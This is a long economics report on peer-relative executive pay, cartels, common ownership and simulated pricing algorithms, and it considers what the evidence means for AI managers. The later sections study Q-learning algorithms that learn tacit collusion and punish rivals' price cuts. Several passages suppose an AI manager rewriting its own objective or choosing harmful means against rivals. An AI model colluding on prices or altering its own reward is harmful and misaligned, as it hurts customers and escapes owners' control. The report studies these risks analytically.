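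The theory predicts that rivals' results should carry more weight in a manager's pay, relative to the firm's own results, when products are closer substitutes. Aggarwal and Samwick had no direct measure of substitution, so they used industry concentration, assuming that firms in concentrated industries have fewer close substitutes. The estimates below show how much yearly pay changes for every extra $1,000 of shareholder returns.

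| Industry concentration | Own firm's returns | Rivals' returns |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.11 cents | 32.66 cents |
| Median | 4.07 cents | 15.61 cents |
| Highest | 8.03 cents | −1.44 cents |

They formally tested whether the ratio of the own-firm figure to the rivals' figure rises with concentration, and found that it does, with a p-value of 0.0006 at the median industry. The rivals' figure turns negative only in about the most concentrated 4% of industries. When they widened the definition of rivals to very broad industry groups, the main regression no longer supported the theory, which is roughly what one would expect if executives care only about close competitors.

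These estimates support strategic delegation less than they first appear to. At the median, rivals' returns count for almost four times as much as the firm's own, while in the price model a sensible owner never gives the rival's profit more weight than its own. The ratio is probably this high because the pay figures leave out shares the executive already holds. Aggarwal and Samwick cite an earlier estimate that a chief executive's wealth rises by $3.25 for every $1,000 of shareholder returns, $2.50 of it through such shares. For chief executives alone, they estimate the effect of rivals' returns at about 40 cents. Together, these figures imply a θ of roughly −0.12, which is at least a plausible size, though the estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples.

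Concentration is also a poor stand-in for substitution, because a few large firms can sell nearly identical goods.

There are other reasons why pay might rise with rivals' results. A good year for the industry makes its executives more attractive to other employers, so a board may pay more to keep them. Boards also reward some luck, as the oil companies did. Studies also disagree about whether pay rises or falls with rivals' results. Gibbons and Murphy had found that raises were smaller when the industry did well, and Albuquerque (2009) later found signs of RPE when the peers were firms of similar size in the same industry. The data show fairly well that many boards weren't penalising executives for their close rivals' success, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

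### Group pay as an aid to collusion

Strategic delegation raises prices even in a single round. A negative θ can also help managers sustain a collusive price over time. In *Strategic Managerial Incentive Compensation In Japan*, Joh (1999) looked for this effect in the pay of managers at 796 Japanese firms between 1968 and 1992. She contrasts RPE, which makes a manager's effort easier to judge but hinders collusion, with what she calls strategic group performance evaluation, under which pay rises with the whole industry's profit.

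The δ* formulas from the previous section show how much group pay could help when each manager's reward also includes half of the rival's profit (θ = −0.5). In the quantity market, δ* falls only from 0.53 to about 0.51, because the manager gains less by cheating but also loses less in the price war that follows. When firms set prices for identical goods, undercutting still leads to a price war with zero profit, and δ* falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

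Joh found that managers' pay rose with industry profit, and that the link was stronger in competitive industries than in concentrated ones, and in slow-growing industries than in fast-growing ones. This fits her explanation, under which owners would use group pay mainly where collusion is hard to sustain. Collusion is easier to sustain in a market with few firms. It is also easier in a growing market, where a firm that cheats risks larger future profits, so managers need less extra reason to cooperate.

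Japanese companies reported only their boards' total pay, which left out much of what directors earned as employees, so the figures may miss part of each manager's reward. *Executive Compensation in Japan from Tax Records* (2011) used tax filings to measure executives' total incomes, and found that pay depended on the size of the firm but not on its accounting profit or stock returns. This makes a carefully designed strategic contract look less likely, but the paper compares executives in 2004, long after Joh's period, and a comparison across firms can't rule out that pay follows industry profit from year to year.

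A change in American antitrust enforcement gives better evidence about motive. In 2013, the Justice Department decided to close several regional offices, which weakened enforcement against nearby firms. Ha, Ma and Žaldokas (2024), in *Motivating Collusion*, found that those firms then tied executive pay more closely to the performance of local rivals. The firms also lengthened the vesting periods of chief executives' awards, which gives them more reason to care about future profits and so works like a higher δ.

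Luck and outside job offers don't easily explain why pay would change at firms near a closed office. But the study measures only pay, so it shows what boards may have wanted, not whether a cartel formed. Ha, Ma and Žaldokas (2021) see such contracts as a way to align executives' interests with shareholders', since executives can personally face criminal prosecution. An AI manager can't go to prison, so an owner wouldn't need to compensate it for that risk.

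### Owners with shares in several rivals

So far each owner has wanted only its own firm to do well. But many large investors hold shares in competing companies, so they bear part of a rival's loss. The price cut from the start of the report earns firm 1 about $16,000 and costs firm 2 about $31,000, so an investor with 5% of each firm loses about $780.

*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) proposes that investors who own shares in competing firms can reduce competition without telling companies to stop competing, merely by accepting weaker incentives for managers. In the paper's model, a top manager whose pay depends strongly on performance works harder to cut costs. Lower costs lead to lower prices, which take profit from the firm's rivals.

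The textbook quantity market can show the size of this effect. Suppose both firms start with a cost of 0.1 per unit, and manager 1 cuts its firm's cost to 0.07. Firm 1's profit rises by $12,400 a week, firm 2's falls by $5,900, and customers pay slightly less. Somebody who owns only firm 1 would gain from paying a bonus of $8,000 a week for this saving. An investor with equal stakes in both firms would turn it down, because the firms' combined profit rises by only $6,500 a week before the bonus.

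In the model, the top manager responds to a weak bonus by putting in less effort, and the middle managers who set prices maximise profit given the firm's costs. Nobody has to collude or even know who the shareholders are.

Antón and colleagues found the predicted pattern in American executive pay. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership was associated with a 10.5% fall in how strongly a chief executive's wealth depended on the firm's performance. To rule out the possibility that widely diversified investors are simply inattentive owners, they looked at companies already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index. Funds that track the index then bought more of the competitor, so the first company's shareholders acquired a larger interest in its rival, while its own ownership stayed the same. Its chief executive's incentives weakened over the following years,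 with no sign of a change beforehand.

This is good evidence against the inattentive-owner explanation. It is less conclusive about the strategic explanation, because a competitor that joins the S&P 500 has often been growing, and its growth might itself affect the incumbent's pay policy.

Regulators doubted this line of argument. At a 2018 Federal Trade Commission hearing, Commissioner Noah Phillips wanted a clear mechanism of harm before any policy change. Robert Jackson, a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed out that large companies are complicated and that it was far from clear how a top manager's pay would affect the people who set prices. Antón and colleagues quote both men and offer their model as an answer. The model addresses Phillips's concern better than Jackson's, because a coherent mechanism may still be too weak to matter inside a real company.

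Jackson's objection would be much weaker for an AI manager that sets prices itself, since there would be no hierarchy between the reward and the price. The harm would probably also shift from higher costs to higher markups (the gap between price and cost), because in the model common ownership raises costs when middle managers set prices but raises markups when the top manager does. An AI manager doesn't shirk to enjoy a quiet life, so a weak bonus is an odd way to make it compete less. Common owners could instead add the other firm's profit to its reward.

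### Which reasons survive with an AI manager

An AI manager bears no income risk, so the insurance argument for RPE, which is the main argument for a positive θ, doesn't apply to it. The strategic argument for a negative θ, which rewards the manager for a rival's success, still applies because it doesn't depend on risk. Aggarwal and Samwick show that their contracts are the same whether the manager is risk-neutral or risk-averse, although this result relies on a model in which no action requires effort from the manager.

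Owners would still want to remove noise when they judge an AI manager. In the earlier example, the best filter subtracts 75% of the rival's profit, which cuts the variance of the result by 56%. An owner who needed 16 quarters of results to tell a good manager from a mediocre one would then need only 7.

But the owner can get much of this benefit without rewarding harm to a rival. It could subtract the effect of fuel prices, or the average profit of similar firms in other towns. This makes training less noisy, and because the manager can't affect either number, it doesn't change which choice is best. Developers can also test two versions of an AI manager in a simulation with identical demand and cost shocks, which a board can't do with two human candidates. The case for comparing an AI manager with its direct rivals is strongest where nothing else tracks local shocks well.

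An owner can also set an AI manager's incentives more precisely than a human executive's. American law stops executives from betting against their own company's shares, and their contracts have to account for the shares and ambitions they already have. In a training signal, the owner can set θ to any number, though the manager's behaviour may not match it exactly.

In Aggarwal and Samwick's model, customers would be worse off if managers chose their own rewards. When firms set prices, the managers choose rewards that lead them to charge the monopoly price. When firms set quantities, one firm shuts down, and both managers hold a stake in the remaining monopolist's profit. The owner of the closed firm loses badly. Nobody has shown that AI managers would do this, but an owner who lets an AI manager rewrite its own objective no longer decides what the manager is rewarded for.

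### Rewards that rivals can see

Strategic delegation works because the rival reacts to the manager's reward, so the rival has to know it. Katz (1991) found that contracts outsiders can't observe often have no value as commitments. In the quantity example, owner 1 announces θ = 1, and the rival cuts its output to 1/4. Owner 1 could then earn $141,000 instead of $125,000 by secretly switching its manager back to profit and selling 3/8. A rival who expects this has no reason to cut back, so both firms return to selling 1/3.

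An owner can secretly undermine restraint on price in the same way, but it gains little. With both managers at θ = −1/3, an owner who secretly switches its manager to profit raises its firm's profit from 0.469 to 0.473, less than 1%. If the rival notices after one round and both managers pursue profit from then on, each firm earns 0.444. An owner with a discount factor above about 0.14 would therefore keep the original reward. In that case the threat of retaliation sustains the rewards, and the owners are tacitly colluding over rewards instead of prices.

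Public contracts can harm competition more than the simple formula with θ suggests. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) allowed owners to publish more flexible contracts and showed that delegation could then support fully cooperative outcomes. For example, a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the firm's share of monopoly profit, and nothing extra for exceeding it, gains nothing by undercutting rivals.

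Salcedo (2015), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, applied the idea to software. In his model, each firm commits to a pricing algorithm for a while, its rivals may eventually work out what the algorithm does, and firms can revise their own algorithms from time to time. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium brings the firms' joint profits close to the monopoly level. If prices are low, a firm can adopt an algorithm that would raise its price if its rival did. Once the rival has worked this out, raising its own price is profitable. The algorithm serves as an offer that the rival can verify and accept without sending a message.

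The result requires that firms cannot change their algorithm before a rival has time to read it and respond, but real firms can often change their software overnight. It is also easier to quietly change an AI manager's reward than an executive's contract, which usually goes through a board and, at listed American companies, is disclosed in a public filing. Even a rival that obtained a large language model's weights couldn't tell how the model would set prices just by inspecting them.

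Rivals may not need to read anything, though, because a manager that changes prices thousands of times a year shows them a good deal about how it responds. A secret change in its reward might soon show up in its prices. Two shops that buy the same AI manager know even more, since each can learn how the other's manager behaves by watching its own.

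## What peer-relative pay has done to prices and cartels under human executives

In theory, a peer weight lowers prices and makes collusion harder if it is large and applies to real rivals. Most American companies that use RPE meet neither condition. In the rare cases where executives had strong reasons to beat a direct competitor, prices seem to have fallen. But companies in illegal cartels used RPE more than other companies did.

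### Many contracts, small weights

Bongioanni and colleagues studied more than 350,000 pay contracts that American listed companies gave their executives between 2006 and 2021. A contract sets goals, such as a profit target, and pays more the further the executive gets past them. About 650,000 of the goals were absolute, and 77,000 were relative to other firms. But the number of companies using relative goals grew from fewer than 200 in 2006 to more than 550 in 2017.

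Most of that growth came from companies that compared themselves with a stock-market index, which gives a manager almost no reason to hurt any one firm. Contracts with an index covered 484 firms on average, while contracts that named rivals listed about 12. Roughly 40% of the companies using RPE in 2021 used only an index, and another 25% tied less than a fifth of the pay to named rivals.

These contracts imply very small peer weights. Bongioanni and colleagues treat a relative goal as a comparison with the peer group's average, so a group of 12 spreads the weight over 12 firms. If the firms are alike and all of an executive's performance pay depends on beating that average, θ is about 0.08 for each rival. If only a fifth of the pay depends on it, θ is below 0.02. In the textbook two-firm market, a θ of 0.08 raises the critical discount factor only from 0.529 to 0.537.

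To estimate the effect on customers, Bongioanni and colleagues put the weights into a model in which the listed companies compete on quantity, as in the textbook market. The model uses the words in firms' annual-report product descriptions to estimate how closely any two firms compete. The researchers solved it once with the actual weights and once with every weight set to zero.

With the actual weights, output was about 0.09% higher and markups were 0.06% lower. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 0.1% higher, and profits were about 0.1% lower. Total welfare was about 0.05% higher in a typical year. That gap didn't widen as more companies adopted RPE, because most new adopters chose an index. Companies that named rivals cut their prices by about 0.10%, compared with 0.03% for companies that used only an index.

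The researchers then asked what would happen if every company with RPE based all its performance pay on relative goals, using named rivals if it already named any. The welfare gain roughly doubled, to 0.1%. Profits fell further, and by 2021 they were nearly 0.5% lower than under the actual contracts at companies without RPE and about 0.2% lower at companies with it.

These price changes are calculated from a model, not observed. The model assumes managers respond to their contracts exactly as the formula predicts. It bases each firm's objective on performance contracts and leaves out the shares an executive already owns. Including those shares would move θ closer to zero. The model also assumes the firms never collude, so it can't show whether RPE makes cartels less stable.

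### Prices in American shops

In *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, Bloomfield (2023) matched the pay plans of chief executives at 116 listed manufacturers with shop-scanner data on the prices of 294,300 products from 2007 to 2018. The products fall into 1,052 narrow categories. Paper towels and napkins, for example, are in separate categories.

A board might change its chief executive's pay just as prices fall for another reason, such as weak demand. Bloomfield dealt with this by comparing products that the same company sold in the same month. Suppose a company sells a third of all toothbrushes but only a few percent of dish soap. Its chief executive has one pay plan, but cutting toothbrush prices can hurt rivals far more than cutting soap prices. If RPE encourages sabotage, the company's toothbrushes should become cheaper relative to similar brands, while its soap should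 not. Trouble affecting the whole company, or all toothbrush makers, wouldn't produce that pattern.

Bloomfield found the pattern when pay depended on beating peers on accounting measures such as sales or earnings. Prices were about 11% lower in categories where the company had half the market, and about 1.5% lower where it had 5%. Those figures come from an analysis that relies mostly on differences between companies. Comparing products within one company can show only how much more prices fell where its market share was high than where it was low. Bloomfield estimates this difference at roughly 7% to 9% for the same two market shares.

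He found no effect on prices when companies compared share prices instead. A price war affects a rival's share price only indirectly, and executives have cheaper ways to push it down. Bloomfield cites work with two colleagues suggesting that companies with this kind of RPE choose what to disclose in ways that hurt their peers' share prices. The lack of an effect on prices also casts doubt on the estimates by Bongioanni and colleagues, because about two thirds of the relative goals in their data compare share prices or shareholder returns, and their model treats these as comparisons of profit.

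Other details in the price data also fit sabotage. Companies with accounting-based RPE didn't cut prices in categories where none of their named peers competed, and they cut more where customers could switch brands easily. Companies with more than 30% of a category lowered their prices abruptly at the start of the fiscal year in which the new pay plan began. Companies also cut prices in categories that brought in very little of their revenue, which a board is unlikely to have had in mind when designing the pay plan.

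But the evidence comes from few companies, because only 12% of the sample, or about 14 companies, ever used accounting-based RPE. The results held when Bloomfield left out each of the 20 largest companies in turn, so none of those 20 explains the results on its own.

The effect is also much larger than one would expect from the contracts. In the earlier example of two firms setting prices for similar products, one firm would need a θ of about 0.4 to cut its price by 11%, which is five times the weight on each rival in a contract that bases all performance pay on 12 named firms. Chief executives may treat a published goal as an instruction and respond to it more strongly than the money alone would justify. Bloomfield thinks the most credible alternative explanation is that boards change the pay plan as part of a wider decision to compete harder in markets where the firm is strong. In that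 case, adding the clause alone would lower prices by less.

Prices were also lower when chief executives were paid for meeting sales targets, which ignore costs. In categories where the company had half the market, prices were 5% to 6% lower. The cuts came gradually, perhaps because a sales target first leads a company to build more capacity. An owner who rewards an AI manager for revenue might therefore get some of the same aggressive pricing without mentioning rivals.

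### Rivals that name each other

A company can name a competitor as a peer without the competitor naming it back. In the theory, such one-sided comparisons can allow collusion. Feichter, Moers and Timmermans studied what happens when companies name each other in their 2022 paper, *Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness*, which they summarised for SF Magazine.

One study counted competitive moves by the largest American companies from 2006 to 2017, using headlines from about 19,000 media sources. A typical company made about 33 moves a year. Among companies that used relative performance evaluation (RPE), those whose chosen peers most often named them as peers in return made about 36% more moves than those whose peers never did, or roughly a dozen extra a year. Their range of moves was also 19% wider. They tended to spend more on advertising and have lower operating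 margins. The link was stronger when the companies and their peers were similar.

All the companies in that comparison used RPE, so the result doesn't simply reflect a difference between companies that adopt it and companies that don't. However, boards choose the peers, and two companies already competing for the same customers are more likely to name each other. That could produce much of the same pattern.

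The count is also a poor measure of whether customers gained, because it includes lawsuits against competitors, mergers and strategic alliances as well as price cuts and new products. Lower margins suggest that some of the benefit reached customers, although spending on advertising or lawyers lowers margins too.

### Why cartel members used more RPE

Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo found that cartel members often used RPE, which they should rarely do if it prevented collusion. They matched records of cartels that American and European authorities had convicted with the pay plans of 2,026 companies from 1998 to 2014. Of these companies, 106 belonged to a detected cartel at some point.

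Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other companies to compare their chief executive with named peers. They were about 130% more likely to do so in the more concentrated half of industries, with no clear difference in the less concentrated half. Members that used relative performance evaluation (RPE) also chose closer competitors as peers, with product-similarity scores more than twice as high as those of other companies' peers. Cartel members were about as likely as other companies to use an index for the comparison.

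Bloomfield and colleagues explain this through sabotage. A cartel limits what each member can charge or sell, so a board can pay its chief executive relative to close competitors with less risk of a price war. In an industry with many small firms, one executive can't do much harm to the others, so a cartel has little effect on that risk.

Spending patterns support this explanation. Among companies outside cartels, those with RPE had higher sales, costs and advertising relative to their assets, and spent more per dollar of sales. RPE was not linked to this aggressive behaviour among cartel members.

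The explanation seems to require boards to know about the cartel. In 35% of European cases, the official record mentions that large shareholders knew. A board could also reach the same result without knowing, by trial and error, keeping pay plans that seem to work and dropping those that seem to lose money.

Better evidence comes from cartels that the authorities broke up, because a break-up removes the limit on sabotage. In an earlier draft, Bloomfield and colleagues report that 9.0% of companies dropped RPE in the year their cartel ended, compared with 1.8% otherwise. Executive turnover didn't explain the change, and other parts of the pay plans stayed much the same. By the second year after the break-up, the rate was back to normal.

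The published percentages imply that the fivefold increase reflects only about ten companies dropping RPE at that point. But the 9.0% includes companies that had no RPE to drop, so the rate among companies that used it must have been higher.

Bloomfield and colleagues also checked whether causation runs from pay to cartels, since RPE might make competition so unpleasant that managers form a cartel to escape it. They found that cartel membership predicted later use of RPE, but use of RPE didn't predict later membership.

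It is harder to rule out that RPE helps the authorities catch cartels. All 81 European cartels in the data had at least one member that won lenient treatment by cooperating with the authorities. A manager whose pay depends on beating rivals has an extra reason to report them, because the rivals then pay the heavier fines. Cartels whose members use RPE might therefore be less stable, and so appear more often in the conviction records. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that RPE could affect detection and that their data can't show whether it does. But better detection wouldn't easily explain why companies dropped RPE after a cartel broke up.

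### What the cartel evidence means for the theory

The cartel study shows that the kind of RPE companies use doesn't reliably prevent explicit collusion. This fits the theory, in which small peer weights barely change the critical discount factor. Besides threatening a price war, cartel members can also agree on prices, check one another's sales and compensate a member that loses out. A weight close to 1 on every rival might still make a cartel unattractive, but none of these studies included companies with such pay.

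The study also can't show how RPE affects tacit collusion, because it identifies colluding companies from cartel convictions. An AI manager that keeps prices high without communicating would not appear in conviction records.

This evidence weakens the case for regulators to treat a contract that rewards beating rivals as a sign that the company competes. Such a contract isn't good evidence of a cartel either. About 3% of the yearly company records in the sample come from cartel members, so even if members are 60% more likely than other companies to use relative performance evaluation, they account for only about 5% of the records that show it.

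RPE against close rivals would probably lower prices most where a few large companies compete without a cartel. The study implies that the boards of those companies also have the most reason to avoid it, which may be the most discouraging part for customers.

### When collusion becomes safer

Ha and colleagues studied the Justice Department's 2013 closure of four of its seven regional antitrust offices. In the affected states, the ratio of local antitrust cases to national and international ones fell from 0.4 to 0.12, while elsewhere it stayed at about 0.3.

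The researchers compared companies that had local rivals and were now farther from an antitrust office with companies whose office hadn't changed or that had no local rivals. For every extra 100 miles from an office, a 10% rise in the local rivals' share prices added about 0.2% more to a chief executive's pay than it had before. Stock awards also rose, by about $265,000 at a company worth $5 billion, although Ha and colleagues emphasise the longer vesting periods instead in the published article.

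Most of the change in how pay followed rivals' results came from boards' discretion, not from new clauses in written pay plans. The change was larger for cash than for shares, probably because boards can adjust cash bonuses quickly.

There are some signs that this change affected competition. Among the industries most exposed to the closures, gross margins rose in those where most firms had raised their stock awards. *CEO Compensation and Product Market Collusion* (Ha, Ma and Žaldokas, 2021), a short summary of the project, reports that margins also rose at companies without explicit RPE. Neither result proves that anyone colluded, since margins can rise for many reasons.

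The two studies seem to disagree about what pay suits collusion. Boards near the closed offices made pay rise more with rivals' success, while cartel members were more likely to reward executives for beating rivals. This may be because a board that wants its chief executive to start cooperating has to make rivals' success attractive, but can go back to filtering luck out of pay once a cartel has fixed prices. The studies also measured pay differently, as Bloomfield and colleagues read the written goals and Ha and colleagues estimated how pay actually moved. Nobody has tested whether boards change pay in this way by following the same companies before, during and after a cartel.

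Boards became more willing to reward executives for rivals' success after the offices closed, which suggests that stronger enforcement would make them less willing. Ha and colleagues didn't observe such a change, and boards might respond less to an office opening than they did to one closing.

### How much depends on human executives

The findings about enforcement depend most on human traits. Besides the threat of prison, Ha and colleagues point to executives' concern for their careers and reputations. The changes in pay were larger for chief executives near retirement, who have less reason to care about distant profits, and in places where executives can change jobs easily, which probably makes reputation matter more. An AI manager has none of these concerns unless somebody builds them in, so weaker enforcement might affect its prices without changing its reward.

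The cartel finding depends partly on risk aversion, because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that boards use RPE to protect executives from bad luck. But a cartel would also make peer comparison safer for an owner who uses it only to judge an AI manager's performance.

Some companies may also use RPE to retain chief executives. De Angelis and Grinstein (2019) found evidence that it helps by letting a company commit to paying them for talent they have shown relative to others. This reason has no close equivalent in software, because a rival firm can't hire away an AI manager that its owner controls, although a software supplier might charge more for a successful one.

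The price cuts depend least on human psychology, since they require only a manager that pursues its reward and has enough market share to hurt the firms it is compared with. The effect is probably weaker in human companies, because chief executives usually own shares in their firm and rarely set prices themselves. The reward's weight on peer performance would have its full effect on an AI manager that sets prices directly and owns no shares.

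Bloomfield's 11% could still be too high an estimate for an AI manager if part of it came from a wider change in strategy, or from executives who care about winning for its own sake. Human executives may also limit themselves to price cuts and advertising because other ways of hurting a rival could ruin them personally. An owner can't assume that an AI manager with the same reward would choose the same methods.

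## Whether pricing algorithms learn to collude in simulations

Simulated pricing algorithms resemble AI managers more closely than human executives do. In the simulations described here, each algorithm learns by trial and error, is rewarded only for its own firm's profit (a peer weight, θ, of zero), and cannot send messages. Prices often end up well above the competitive benchmark. Economists disagree about whether the algorithms keep prices high through threats or have never learned to undercut each other. Changing the reward might have different effects in the two cases.

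### Two algorithms and fifteen prices

Most later work builds on a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Firm 1's share of the customers is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. A firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and some altogether, but never all of them. At the competitive benchmark both firms charge about 1.47, each earns 0.223 per period, and 6% of customers buy nothing. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, each earns 0.337 and 27% buy nothing.

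The algorithms choose at the same moment from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation it keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of charging each of the 15 prices, which makes 3,375 estimates. After every period it updates one of them:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

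The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much the latest experience counts. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The last term takes future profits into account, so a price that earns little now can still get a high estimate if it is expected to lead to higher profits later.

Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and do so again, earning 0.323 each. Earning that forever would be worth 0.323/0.05 = 6.46. An algorithm that estimates this value at 6.00 raises its estimate to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.323 + 0.95 × 6.00), or 6.003. Q-learning is slow because one visit closes less than 1% of the gap and leaves the other 3,374 estimates unchanged.

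An algorithm also has to try prices that currently look bad to find out whether they are. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues treated a run as finished once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. With α and β in the middle of the ranges they tried, runs took 850,000 periods on average. The profit gain (Δ) was between 70% and 90% across all 10,000 combinations of α and β, and 85% in the main experiment.

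Although the two algorithms were identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the main experiment's runs. They settled on constant but different prices in another 37% and cycled in the rest. Guigou and de Lamirande argued that unequal peer weights can help a cartel, assuming that managers could find an unequal split of the market without talking. Algorithms do seem able to find unequal splits by trial and error, though not necessarily the ones the theory requires. When one firm's unit cost was 0.25 instead of 1, Δ fell only to 71%, and the firm with the higher cost took a disproportionate share of the gain.

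Δ was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In older laboratory experiments, groups of four or more people almost never colluded without talking, although some newer experiments find levels of collusion close to the algorithms'. Random entry and exit reduced collusion more than adding firms did. When one firm kept leaving the market and coming back, Δ fell below 60% and price cuts were often profitable.

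### After a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested trained pairs for retaliation with the one-period forced price cut described earlier.

If both firms charge 1.78, the most profitable cut is to about 1.60, which raises the cheater's profit for that period from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival cuts its price to about 1.54 and the cheater also keeps its price low, so each earns roughly 0.25. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the cheater loses 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. Across all runs, cheating was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

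After one algorithm cut its price slightly, both next charged even less than that reduced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. Settings of α and β that produced harsher retaliation also tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. An algorithm with no memory can't retaliate against a price cut, and without memory the profit gain was small. An algorithm with a low discount factor (δ) gives little weight to future profits, so it has little reason to fear retaliation. At δ = 0.35 the profit gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse price grid. In theory, collusion in this market requires a δ of at least about 0.40 if a single price cut ends cooperation for ever. If clumsy learning alone explained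 the high prices, they should have persisted after both changes. The second test doesn't isolate the fear of retaliation, though, because lowering δ also changes how fast the algorithm learns, and the profit gain rose slightly again at even lower values of δ.

### Firms that take turns

Rival programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same instant, so Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices. Demand was the same as in the textbook market, with its monopoly price of 1/2, but the firms set prices and customers bought from the cheaper one. Each algorithm chose from seven prices and saw only its rival's current price.

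After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive level and neither algorithm could do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of these runs, the firms earned the full monopoly profit. When one algorithm in those runs was forced to cut its price, a downward price spiral followed, and the algorithm that cut its price lost more than it had gained. The price then jumped back to 1/2.

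With 25 prices to choose from, the algorithms almost never reached an equilibrium. They undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. Average profits were still above Klein's competitive benchmark. Within a run, the same firm always bore the cost of jumping to the high price, and its rival benefited without sharing that cost. An owner who dismissed a manager for earning less than its rival could therefore end the cycle by removing the manager that keeps prices up.

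### Genuine and spurious collusion

*Learning to Charge More* explains that Calvano and colleagues later called collusion genuine if it meets Harrington's reward-and-punishment definition, and spurious if the algorithms have failed to find profitable price cuts.

Firms would probably soon replace an algorithm that was missing easy profits, so spurious collusion should disappear. Genuine collusion could last even if firms kept looking for better software, since no replacement could earn more by undercutting.

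Some simulations clearly produce spurious collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to Waltman and Kaymak (2008), who had Q-learning algorithms choose quantities. Output fell below the competitive level, but it fell further when the algorithms had no memory and put no weight on future profits, which threats of retaliation can't explain.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how pricing algorithms can learn to collude. Suppose two algorithms without memory can each charge a high or a low price. Each firm earns 10 when both charge the high price and 6 when both charge the low one. A firm that charges the high price alone earns nothing. Both algorithms have been charging the high price and value it at 10, and then both drift to the low price at about the same time. Their estimates for the low price settle at 6, but their estimates for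 the high price stay at 10 because neither is charging it, so both return to the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

The coupling disappears if the algorithms update both estimates every period, including the one for the price they didn't charge. During the low-price spell, each algorithm's estimate for the high price would fall, because that price would have earned nothing, and the algorithm would stop returning to it. More experimentation can also reduce collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites simulations in which Q-learning algorithms that experimented enough did not collude at all.

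### Too slow and too alike

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) makes the fullest case against reading these simulations as evidence of a cartel risk. One of its objections is that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, 99% of the value of a steady profit lies in the first 90 periods. If an algorithm needs 850,000 periods to learn to collude, the resulting profits are worth practically nothing at the time it starts learning. If prices change once an hour, 850,000 periods is 97 years.

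Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms would train their algorithms in a simulator before using them. The second reply holds only if an algorithm can collude with a rival it didn't train with. When they paired trained algorithms that had not trained together and let them keep learning, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. That is still tens of thousands of periods, or years in a market where prices change hourly.

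The other objection is that the two firms are implausibly alike. *Artificial Collusion* notes that both use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start learning at the same moment. They also stick with the algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule the paper considers does better. Den Boer and colleagues think firms would probably need an explicit agreement to be this well synchronised. Carissimo (2025) models the choice of algorithm as a game in which each designer tunes an algorithm against its rivals' to maximise its own payoff.

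Some of this sameness isn't essential. Klein reports similar results when one algorithm's learning rate is fixed and the other's varies. Two firms could also have the same software without any agreement, because they bought it from the same supplier. It is harder to explain why both firms would start with untrained software on the same day and then ignore a better rule.

This objection also depends partly on the one about time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) summarises den Boer and colleagues as arguing that committing to a learning algorithm can make sense if the firm is patient or the algorithm learns fast enough. Faster learning would therefore weaken both objections.

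The simulations may also use different pricing algorithms from the ones firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that most of the experiments rely on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it. Klein thinks firms are unlikely to rely on Q-learning alone and treats his results as a proof of concept.

### Pairing trained algorithms with strangers

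Den Boer and colleagues also questioned the forced price cut as a test. They showed that strategies that aren't punishment schemes can produce a price drop followed by a recovery, and concluded that a proper test would have to check every possible way of cheating. They did this for a market with two prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reported a larger check in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million periods each, then switched learning off. They measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

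Algorithms playing their own training partners scored 0.67. In 2,000 random pairings of algorithms from separate runs, the score fell to 0.13. It was about as low, at 0.14, when both algorithms came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The algorithms had learned to work with one particular partner, and almost none of that carried over to other partners. There is at least one exception. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which algorithms that could see only their own last price kept colluding with algorithms they had not trained with.

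They then looked for signs of a threat. When they forced one algorithm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it would after being undercut. They also programmed an opponent that charged a high price until a rival undercut it, and then competed forever. About 77% of the trained algorithms undercut it within four periods, ending its cooperation.

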